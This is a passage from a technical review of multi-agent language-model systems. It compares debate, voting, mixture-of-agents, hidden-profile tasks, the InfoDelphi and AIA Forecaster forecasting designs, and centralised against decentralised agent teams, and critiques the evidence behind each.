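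Having a mixed group vote without debating separates the benefit of mixing models from the benefit of discussion. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting for 80 teams of three small open models. Three rounds of debate averaged 88.4% accuracy, while a vote over the same number of independent answers (nine) from the same models averaged 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Mixed teams overturned wrong first-round majorities more often than teams made up of copies of one model (63.7% against 42.9%), but voting was still more accurate than debate. Accuracy rose with the strength of a team's members rather than with their variety.

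Giving copies of one model different personalities was no substitute for mixing models. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned agents characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, accuracy fell. It fell even with the most varied sets of characters, though less than with near-identical ones.

The results also depend on which models are paired. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents, five from each of two models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better of the two single-model teams. On hard arithmetic problems, a debate between Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen agents alone. But on the same problems, Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% together, while Llama agents alone scored 39.3% and Ministral agents alone scored 20.7%.

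Mixture-of-agents has the same trade-off between quality and variety. In the original 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues got better results with drafts from several models than with repeated drafts from one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, took all six drafts from the strongest model and scored 65.7% on the preference test AlpacaEval 2.0, against 59.1% with drafts from six models. They suspect that the original comparison used a weaker model for its repeated drafts.

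They also tested accuracy with three specialised models. Six drafts from the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixtures on general knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics, though by only 0.1 points on general knowledge. This approach requires knowing which model is best for each subject. When the test combined subjects in which different models excelled, two mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

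Schneider and Schramm's forecasting experiment offers some support for mixing models, since discussion improved the forecasts of mixed groups but not of groups made up of copies of a single model. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study of logic puzzles, also favours mixing, but only modestly. Its puzzles involved knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements, discussing one character at a time.

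Debate raised the share of puzzles that groups solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. These gains are much larger than most debates achieve, perhaps because agents can check each role against the statements. However, the study did not test a single agent with the same amount of computation, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, settled any roles on which the group had no majority.

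The agents' initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of success. In a regression that controlled for puzzle size and other factors, groups that started with 10 percentage points more of the roles right finished about 6 points higher. Groups with no clear initial majority finished 8.5 points higher than those with one, which suggests that early disagreement can be useful, although the stronger tie-breaking model may have contributed. A varied team of strong models did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano, but its members also differed in ability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

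Weak models rarely resisted a wrong majority. When most of the group was wrong about a character's role, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the mixed teams.

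## What happens when the evidence is split among the agents?

When agents hold different evidence, they can tell one another something new, so discussion can improve even an ideal reader's answer. Real groups get only part of this benefit, and in most tests they do much worse than one agent with all the evidence, because agents don't mention decisive facts or don't change their minds when they hear them. The main exception is InfoDelphi, a forecasting system that beat single agents that had access to every document.

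### A hidden profile with four agents

A hidden profile is a group task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and individual members hold the facts that reveal the right one. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study human groups. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that people in these groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

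Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose a destination in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it. Each agent also has one private fact:

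- Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. A vote without discussion would probably fail no matter how many agents voted, because every agent starts with the same misleading picture.

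In symbols, let X_shared be what everyone reads and X₁, …, X_K the agents' private evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that messages can add information about the outcome Y only if

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0

The agents' private evidence has to be assessed as a whole, because pieces that are useless separately can together determine the answer. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. All three tosses are needed to answer it, since odd and even remain equally likely to anyone who knows only two.

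By the data processing inequality, a group whose evidence is split among its agents can't predict more accurately than an ideal reader who has all of it. Experiments therefore usually compare the group with a single agent that has all the evidence.

### How far groups fall short

Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which the facts can be divided among agents, and tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups that discussed divided facts. The best groups, of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, scored 67.1%, which was 31 percentage points below the same model with all the facts.

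GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept only those on which, before any discussion, its agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts. This selection guarantees a large gap at the start, but it doesn't determine how much of the gap discussion closes. Discussion closed only part of the gap for people too. On three of the tasks, it raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the same three figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

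Newer models can do much better, though most of those in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) did not. In this August 2026 experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted. Across 400 runs per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

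The weaker models score about as well as random voting would. Four agents who each toss a coin will give the better option a majority 31% of the time, if a two–two tie counts as a failure. Mythos 5 scores far above that level, and over 400 runs the difference is too large to be chance.

According to Anthropic, success requires an agent to recognise that its private fact is pivotal, and the others to trust that agent over an apparent consensus. But telling agents to trust a lone dissenter could lead them to trust an unreliable one. In a companion test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Some models trusted the liar too readily, and their accuracy fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

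### Do agents fail to share evidence or fail to use it?

On HiddenBench, agents failed mainly because they didn't share all their facts. When Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent reveal all its facts in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only instructing agents to share everything was less effective, and GPT-4.1 scored just 46.7% this way on the three tasks used for testing prompts.

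A short structured discussion recovered most of the loss without forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test shows how a group can fail even when its members reveal many of their private facts. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. Every agent saw four shared criteria that favoured a decoy, plus two of six private criteria that favoured the right candidate. The table gives results on 200 questions.

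| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Vote of five agents with divided evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote of thirty answers from divided evidence | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate with divided evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | – |

More votes made the result worse because most agents initially favoured the decoy. Debate did a little better than voting, but no better than exchanging messages about unrelated questions. Those messages seem to have helped by breaking up the false consensus. An agent whose four peers all named the decoy abandoned it 4.4% of the time in a real debate, but 63.0% when the messages were irrelevant.

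All five agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of questions, but they could have shared most of their criteria and still rarely disclosed all of them. If the ten possible disclosures were independent and each occurred about 62% of the time, all ten would occur in only 0.9% of questions. Some agents also held the same criterion, so a group could have pooled all six criteria without every agent disclosing both of its own.

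Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model the pressure to agree with three rates:

- c is the chance that an agent states the majority's answer when its own private answer differs.
- a is the chance that an agent which does so also adopts that answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer.

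When nearly everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the share of agents that are right by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows only if c, the fraction of the time that agents hide their dissent, is below γ/(γ + a), which is about 0.55 when a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6. With those values, the minority grows by 16% per round if c is 0.4 and shrinks by 17% per round if c is 0.7.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing what agents told the group with what they answered when queried separately in private. On three of four sets of tasks, groups gained less from discussion as c rose relative to its critical value. The gain nearly disappeared when agents were forced always to state the majority's answer. Preventing agents from ever stating that answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and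 in private. The mathematical model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start because it tracks agents' answers but not the facts they share.

Mansuri and colleagues therefore measured whether a group pooled enough evidence separately from whether it answered correctly. A group's accuracy was roughly the share of rounds in which it pooled enough evidence, multiplied by its chance of answering correctly in those rounds. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, used sufficient evidence well but pooled it less often, because they tended to share whatever supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, pooled enough evidence more often but used it less well, and it gained more from discussion. More capable models did better in Anthropic's results, which suggests that reasoning models' weakness at pooling evidence is not inevitable.

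### What a probability leaves out

Agents can also report honestly and accurately but still fail to pass on what they know. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate three requirements: the message format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must select the right facts, and the recipient must use them correctly.

Their example of the first requirement involves two agents checking a delivery. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely in each case, each agent correctly gives a 50% probability of a match, whichever type it has seen. Neither agent learns anything from the other's probability, so their expected log loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. If they exchange the connector types instead, they know whether the delivery matches the order, and the loss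 falls to zero.

Probabilities are enough when the agents' private readings are independent once the outcome and the shared evidence are fixed. If the shared evidence alone gives odds of O_S, and n agents report odds of O₁ to Oₙ, the correct combined odds are

O₁ × … × Oₙ / O_S^(n − 1)

Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Three agents all see the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection gives odds of 3 to 1, and each sensor raises its agent's odds to 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds counts the inspection three times, so we divide by 3² to remove the two extra copies. The combined odds are 7³/3², or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Averaging the agents' probabilities would give only 87.5%.

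Chu and Shen tested all three requirements with small open models, mainly Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. In a harder version of the delivery task, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing the underlying facts to a final reader got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had calculated their individual probabilities exactly, so the loss came from reporting probabilities instead of the facts.

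In the second task, one agent had a table of error codes and another knew which code mattered. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the second agent asked for the relevant entry, 100 out of 100 answers were correct, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Asking was unnecessary if a program compressed the table enough for all of it to fit. The success of asking also depended on the agents following the procedure. Gemma-4-E4B left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and scored 35 out of 50.

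For the third requirement, the final reader received a complete compressed table of 1,024 entries. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it had more room to reason. It therefore missed the three questions because it failed to use information it had already received.

### When discussion beats one agent with all the facts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, found some cases in which a group with divided evidence beat a single agent with all of it. In their planning tasks, agents designed a menu or assigned jobs to workers with limited resources. Each plan's score was its value as a percentage of the best possible plan's value, or zero if it broke a constraint. Seven models attempted three kinds of task, with and without mathematical tools.

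The single agent did better in 35 of the 42 comparisons. All seven exceptions were in job assignment, the task with the most complicated constraints. For four models, Wang, Yang and colleagues also gave every agent all the facts before the group discussed the problem. The table gives the job-assignment scores without tools.

| Model | Divided facts, discussion | All facts, single agent | All facts, discussion |
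|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Every model scored best when its agents had all the facts and could discuss them, with or without tools. The agents could catch a plan that exceeded its resources, and correcting such an error could raise a score from zero. But the single agent had only one attempt, while the group could talk for up to six rounds. The researchers also switched off the models' internal reasoning. A single agent allowed to check and revise its plan might have gained as much.

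### Forecasting with divided documents

Li, Tao and colleagues designed InfoDelphi to make use of private evidence in forecasting. They tested it on PolyGym, their set of 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, each with up to 30 short documents. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini worked as follows:

1. A program ranked the documents by how well their words matched the question. The top half went to every agent, and the program dealt out the rest so that each document had one private reader. With 30 documents, each agent read 15 shared ones and five private ones.
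2. Each agent gave a probability and its reasons.
3. Each agent read the other agents' probabilities and reasons, then gave a new probability.
4. The program combined the three probabilities, giving more weight to those further from 0.5.

The last step combines the agents' forecasts as log-odds. If ℓⱼ = ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) for agent j's probability pⱼ, the combined log-odds are Σ|ℓⱼ|ℓⱼ / Σ|ℓⱼ|. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have a plain average of 0.67, but this formula gives 0.87 because the most confident agent gets most of the weight.

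| System | Documents each agent reads | Brier score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, plain prompt | None | 0.201 | 66.7 |
| Single agent, step by step | All | 0.216 | 69.9 |
| Self-consistency, average of five samples | All | 0.221 | 69.6 |
| Mixture-of-agents | All | 0.220 | 70.9 |
| Standard debate | All | 0.202 | 73.9 |
| InfoDelphi without discussion | Half, plus a private share | 0.206 | 74.1 |
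| InfoDelphi | Half, plus a private share | 0.178 | 77.9 |

InfoDelphi had the best score on both measures. Extra computation doesn't obviously explain this, because InfoDelphi made six calls with up to 20 documents each, while self-consistency made five with up to 30.

In this design, every agent usually gets the most relevant documents, so an agent can often make a reasonable forecast before the discussion starts. Unlike in a hidden profile, the shared evidence isn't chosen to mislead.

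### Why did single agents with every document lose?

An ideal reader with all 30 documents could never do worse than this group, but the real single agent had a worse Brier score than even an agent with no documents (0.216 versus 0.201). Reading the documents raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 69.9%, so the worse Brier score suggests that they made it overconfident. The agents' forecasts were typically about 0.36 away from 0.5, which only an accuracy of about 86% would justify.

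InfoDelphi's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the main table. Over three runs with GPT-5.4-mini, it averaged a Brier score of 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009). The table's 0.178 therefore came from a better run than usual, and differences of about 0.01 between versions could be noise.

The averaging method may explain the lead. Comparing InfoDelphi and standard debate with two of the paper's variants separates the effect of averaging from the effect of dividing the documents. The table gives Brier scores.

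| Method of averaging | All documents shared | Documents divided |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| More weight to confident agents | 0.193 | 0.178 |

Weighting by confidence improved the score by 0.009 when all the documents were shared and by 0.018 when they were divided. With a plain average, dividing the documents improved it by only 0.006. The averaging method therefore accounts for a good part of the lead over standard debate. Weighting worked because confident forecasts were more reliable. The most extreme quarter of forecasts were right 94.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the least extreme quarter. Nobody tested the same weighting on several samples from a single agent.

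Li, Tao and colleagues emphasise a different cause: agents with different documents make less similar errors. In their model, each agent's error is a weighted sum of a shared part and a private part. If both parts vary equally, the correlation between two agents' errors is 1 when they share all documents and 0.5 when they share half. But the model leaves out errors that the agents share because they are copies of one language model.

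The measurements give this explanation only modest support. Dividing the documents made the variance among the agents' forecasts 1.7 times as large, but InfoDelphi without discussion averaged a Brier score of 0.208 over three runs, only slightly better than the single agent's 0.216. Discussion then removed 73% of the variance. When the program divided the documents at random, discussion removed at least 90%, about as much as with full sharing. The Brier score was still low, at 0.188, so lasting disagreement doesn't seem essential to accurate forecasts.

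Exchanging reasons had a larger effect. When agents saw one another's probabilities without the reasons, the Brier score was 0.211 and accuracy was 70.4%, worse than with no discussion. An agent's probability does reflect its private documents, and Chu and Shen's sensor example shows that probabilities are sometimes sufficient, so Li, Tao and colleagues go too far when they argue that numbers alone cannot carry private information between agents. But a probability alone can't identify a specific fact that the other agents missed. Discussion also helped DeepSeek-V3.2, whose average score improved from 0.184 to 0.163, though Llama-4-Scout improved only from 0.209 to 0.204. A third round made GPT-5.4-mini's forecasts worse.

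Agents may be more likely to notice a key fact when they have fewer documents to read. One question asked whether investors had committed more than $1.8 billion to a public sale of a cryptocurrency called MegaETH. Many documents described huge demand, while a few gave the actual total of $1.39 billion. A single agent with all the documents put the probability at 0.95. The three InfoDelphi agents, each of which read only some of the documents, began at 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03. After the other two cited the total, the first agent lowered its estimate to 0.11.

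In another case, the agents corrected a misreading although none of them had private facts. All three knew that Google had released Gemini 3.0 on 18 November, but they gave probabilities above 0.9 that it would be released "on November 28", apparently reading the date as a deadline. After reading one another's reasons, all three lowered their probabilities to 0.03. Discussion can also make a shared misreading worse. When asked whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, all three agents relied on reports of strikes in June and raised their probabilities from 0.98 to at least 0.995, but the answer was no.

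These examples also show that some PolyGym questions test reading more than forecasting. The Gemini documents already reported the release, and one MegaETH agent cited a Polymarket page that showed the question's outcome. A system that finds such details will score well without being better at predicting uncertain events. The experiment also didn't test a single agent that reads the documents in smaller batches before answering, so we can't tell whether the gain requires several agents or only a better way to read.

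## What changes when a final decision-maker reads the raw inputs?

A final decision-maker that reads the raw inputs can check the other agents' claims, which neither a vote nor a judge that sees only the agents' messages can do. But so far the measured benefit is small. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system with a supervisor that reads ten forecasts and can search the news. The supervisor scored only slightly better than a plain average of ten forecasts. Another supervisor, which read the forecasts but could not search, did worse than the average.

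### Four ways to end a protocol

Suppose three agents forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March. Two of them give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.76 because growth is weak. The third gives 0.03 because it has read that the bank moved its March meeting to April. The protocol could end in four ways:

- **Vote or average.** A program combines the answers and ignores the reasons. The majority says yes, and the mean is 0.53.
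- **Consensus.** The agents revise until they agree. The third agent may persuade the others, or it may give way to them.
- **Judge without the inputs.** A further agent reads the three arguments and decides. It learns of the claim about the meeting but can't check it.
- **Final decision-maker with the inputs.** A further agent reads the arguments and can also look at the bank's calendar. If the meeting has moved, it can lower the forecast almost to zero.

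The table sorts systems from earlier sections, along with the AIA Forecaster, by their last step.

| Ending | What the last step uses | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Vote or average | The agents' answers | Self-consistency, most debates on exam questions, InfoDelphi |
| Consensus | The agents' own revisions | The original debates of Du and colleagues, the consensus design of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov |
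| Judge without the inputs | Messages, sometimes with reference material | *BLUEmed*, the chains of Ao and colleagues |
| Final decision-maker with the inputs | Messages and the original question or record | Meta-prompting, mixture-of-agents, the hospital system of Hou and colleagues |
| Mixed | Depends on the case | *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, the AIA Forecaster |

In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, the attending physician rereads the hospital note only when specialists disagree about a diagnosis. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor also focuses on disagreements.

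A system can be called "centralised" whether or not its final decision-maker reads the raw inputs. A result for centralised systems is therefore little evidence about the effect of access to the inputs unless the study also describes what the central agent reads.

### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

A final step that can only choose among the agents' answers will fail whenever all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) expresses this as a limit: if β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no method that returns one model's answer can have an accuracy above 1 − β. The limit applies to votes and to judges that must pick a winner.

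Chen also shows that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine β. Suppose three models each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. Any two models are then both wrong on 25% of the questions, but there are many ways for the three sets of errors to overlap. These are the two extremes:

| | All three right | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | Majority vote | Perfect chooser |
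|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Second case | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

A judge that could recognise right answers would be extremely valuable in the first case but no better than a vote in the second. The models' individual accuracy and pairwise correlations would not be enough to determine which case applied.

A final decision-maker that can write its own answer isn't bound by this limit, because it can return an answer that no agent proposed. Agents in a debate can also reach an answer that none of them gave at first. But both the decision-maker and the debating agents can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

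### How the AIA Forecaster works

Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, built the AIA Forecaster for yes-or-no questions about future events. It normally uses OpenAI's o3 model and works as follows:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and can use what it finds to decide what to look for next.
2. Each agent gives a probability and its reasoning.
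3. The supervisor reads the ten sets of reasoning and identifies points on which they disagree or are unclear.
4. It searches for information that could settle those points. It might check a claim, or look up how often similar events have happened.
5. It gives a new probability and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low.
6. If its confidence is high, its forecast replaces the mean of the ten. Otherwise the system keeps the mean.
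7. A formula moves the result away from 0.5.

The supervisor reads the agents' reasoning instead of the full articles behind it, but it can search for more information. This works well for settling disputes about facts, such as whether a meeting has moved, but less well for catching a fact that all ten agents overlooked, because the supervisor's searches start from the agents' disagreements.

Alur and colleagues added the searches after trying a simpler method, in which they asked a model to read all the forecasts, weigh their merits and give a final estimate. This was less accurate than taking the mean of the forecasts, and the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions in its reasoning.

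The main comparison used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. The next table gives the Brier scores.

| Final step | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor chooses one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten forecasts | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches, with the mean as fallback | 0.1125 |

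The searching supervisor improved on the mean by 0.0015, or about 1.3%, which could easily be chance. Alur and colleagues twice scored a single forecast picked at random for each question, and got 0.1182 and 0.1199. Those two scores differ by 0.0017, more than the supervisor's gain.

A sample of 498 questions may also be too small to detect a change of 0.0015 reliably. By the sample-size formula from the section on forecasting, the chance of detecting it reaches 80% only if the change has a standard deviation of about 0.012 or less across questions. The smallest such standard deviation in Schneider and Schramm's experiment was 0.051. The supervisor's may be lower because the fallback leaves some forecasts unchanged, but it would have to be about a quarter of that or less.

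The gain may also disappear once the final formula is applied. Applying that formula to the plain mean gives a Brier score of 0.1076, the same score Alur and colleagues report for their full system, so these figures provide no evidence that the supervisor improves the finished forecast.

### Did access to evidence make the difference?

The gap between the two supervisors that write their own forecasts is larger, at 0.0043. Only one of them could search, so this comparison comes close to testing the effect of giving the final decision-maker access to evidence. But the searching supervisor was also instructed to look for disagreements, and the system discarded its forecast unless its confidence was high.

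The fallback alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose a supervisor's forecasts have a squared error 0.01 lower than the mean's on the 20% of questions where it is most confident, and 0.006 higher on the rest. Using all its forecasts would raise the average error by 0.0028, which is how far the supervisor without search fell behind the mean. Using only its confident forecasts, and the mean elsewhere, would lower the average error by 0.002, even though the supervisor's judgment is the same. Testing a supervisor that has the fallback but can't search would separate the effect of the fallback from that of search.

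Another difficulty is that a search run after the event may reveal the outcome. For example, a search about a company's share price returned a figure from a year after the intended cut-off because the web page displayed a live price. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every response that an automated check flagged hardly changed the Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, this test left out the supervisor, which searches for the facts that would settle a disagreement. A leak could therefore affect its forecasts more than the average agent's.

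Other parts of the system made a larger difference than the supervisor:

- Without search, the Brier score was 0.1230 instead of 0.1140.
- Averaging ten forecasts improved the score of a single forecast from 0.1182 to 0.1140.
- The final formula improved the mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

The formula multiplies the log-odds of a forecast p by √3:

ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = √3 × ln(p/(1 − p))

The formula changes a forecast of 0.70 to 0.81. Alur and colleagues use it because they found that language models' forecasts are too close to 0.50. If events forecast at 0.70 happen 81% of the time, the change removes the error. If they happen 70% of the time, it worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.013. The formula therefore suits o3's forecasts better than those of an overconfident model. Any group or single agent can use it.

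InfoDelphi ends in a weighted average instead of a final reader. On the PolyGym questions, it had a better Brier score than all ten methods that Li, Tao and colleagues compared it with, including a version of the AIA Forecaster. But every method had to use the same fixed set of documents, so a supervisor could not search for anything new. InfoDelphi's lead may also come from its weighting or from how it divides the documents, so the result doesn't show that averages are generally better than supervisors.

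### Messages, evidence or both

Another experiment by Alur and colleagues comes closer to separating the value of messages from that of evidence. It used 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. The market price works like a message from other forecasters because it summarises what traders believe, and news searches provide evidence. The next table shows the Brier score with and without each.

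| | No market price | Market price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The model did best when it had both search and the price, but on these questions the evidence from search helped more. Search improved the score by about 0.03 whether or not the model saw the price, and the price improved it by about 0.01 whether or not the model could search.

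The model that saw the market price but couldn't search scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price. An ideal reader would never lose accuracy this way. With search, the model improved on the price, which suggests that a reader needs its own evidence to know when to depart from a good summary.

With only 76 questions, these differences are uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show how a reader responds to persuasive arguments, because a price contains none.

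On a harder set of questions, the market was more accurate than the AIA Forecaster. Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, and asked about each one at five different dates. The forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted average that gave about a third of the weight to the forecaster and the rest to the market scored 0.106, better than either alone. A fixed formula can therefore combine two sources usefully without any agent reading both, although finding good weights requires past questions with known outcomes.

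### Central coordinators and peer groups

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The single agents and groups had the same prompts, tools and computation budgets. In the centralised design, an orchestrator gives work to other agents and combines their reports. In the decentralised design, the agents debate and vote. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over eight or nine models.

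| Benchmark | Single agent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts online) | 31.8 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

The centralised design beat the decentralised one on two of these benchmarks and lost on three, never by more than five points. The task mattered much more. Both designs did far better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could examine company filings, news and operations, but far worse at Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before. On a sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which involves work at a computer's command line, the centralised design completed 27.8% of the tasks and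 the single agent 34.4%.

Most of these tasks involve using tools and dividing up work, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction. The orchestrator is a central decision-maker, but other agents gather much of the material, and it doesn't necessarily read everything they found.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a single agent's success rate was the most reliable guide to whether a group would help. Once a single agent completed about 45% of the tasks, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule was right in 15 of 16 tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The researchers call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Decentralised groups on WorkBench were an exception, gaining 3.5 points although single agents already completed 62.9% of the tasks.

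The study is also known for its claim that coordination amplifies errors 17.2 times when agents work independently and 4.4 times when an orchestrator is in charge. These figures, which come from an analysis of the agents' logs, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents already failed about half the time. The ratio of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

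The published article makes the narrower claim that the effect of error amplification depends on how well a single agent performs (p = 0.030). The evidence for this is modest, because it was one of 19 effects tested in the statistical model and is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed more and less capable models from the same company in centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. For each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, teams with stronger workers and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with the opposite arrangement. The workers search for the facts in this task, so even a capable orchestrator may have little to work with if they miss the important ones. To solve that problem, the last agent would need access to the sources as well as the original question.

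### Teams as distributed systems

In *Language model teams as distributed systems* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues offer a theory of why the task matters so much. They apply the study of distributed computing, in which many computers work on one job, to teams of language models, and report that the benefits of larger teams follow classical laws from that field.

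The best-known such law is Amdahl's law. If a share f of a job can be divided equally among n workers and the rest can't be divided, the job gets faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/n)

With f = 0.9, four workers finish about 3.1 times as fast as one. With f = 0.5, they are only 1.6 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than twice as fast as one. Agents can often divide up the search for documents, but weighing all the evidence to reach one probability is harder to divide, so extra agents may help a forecast mainly at the research stage. However, Amdahl's law concerns speed, and a faster forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

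Mieczkowski and colleagues also report that centralised and decentralised teams have different weaknesses, as the theory predicts. In distributed computing, a central coordinator can delay or mislead the whole system if it fails. Without a coordinator, the workers must exchange more messages and may end up with inconsistent versions of the work. A final decision-maker has the same weakness as a central coordinator, since its mistake becomes the system's answer. The AIA Forecaster limits the damage from such mistakes by falling back to the mean.

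*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared a single agent with a group of agents on simulated Mars rover decisions. The single agent read the whole scenario, while the group had separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent made slightly more correct decisions with both OpenAI models tested, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction. It also used far fewer tokens and generally reported fewer hazards that didn't exist. This supports giving one agent the complete input, but it doesn't show what would happen if that agent also read specialists' reports.

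### Using the final step selectively

A protocol can also limit discussion to cases where it is likely to help. *iMAD* starts a debate only when the first answer looks doubtful. The model of answer changes in the section on lost answers shows why this could help. In its example, debate corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right ones wrong, so a group that starts with 90 right answers out of 100 ends with 84.

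Now suppose a check identifies 20 doubtful questions, of which the first answer is right on 12 and wrong on eight. Debating only these would correct 2.4 answers on average and spoil 1.2. The protocol would gain 1.2 correct answers instead of losing six, and it would run 20 debates instead of 100. This gain depends on how well doubt predicts error, because if the check flagged questions at random, the 20 debates would still lose 1.2 correct answers on average.

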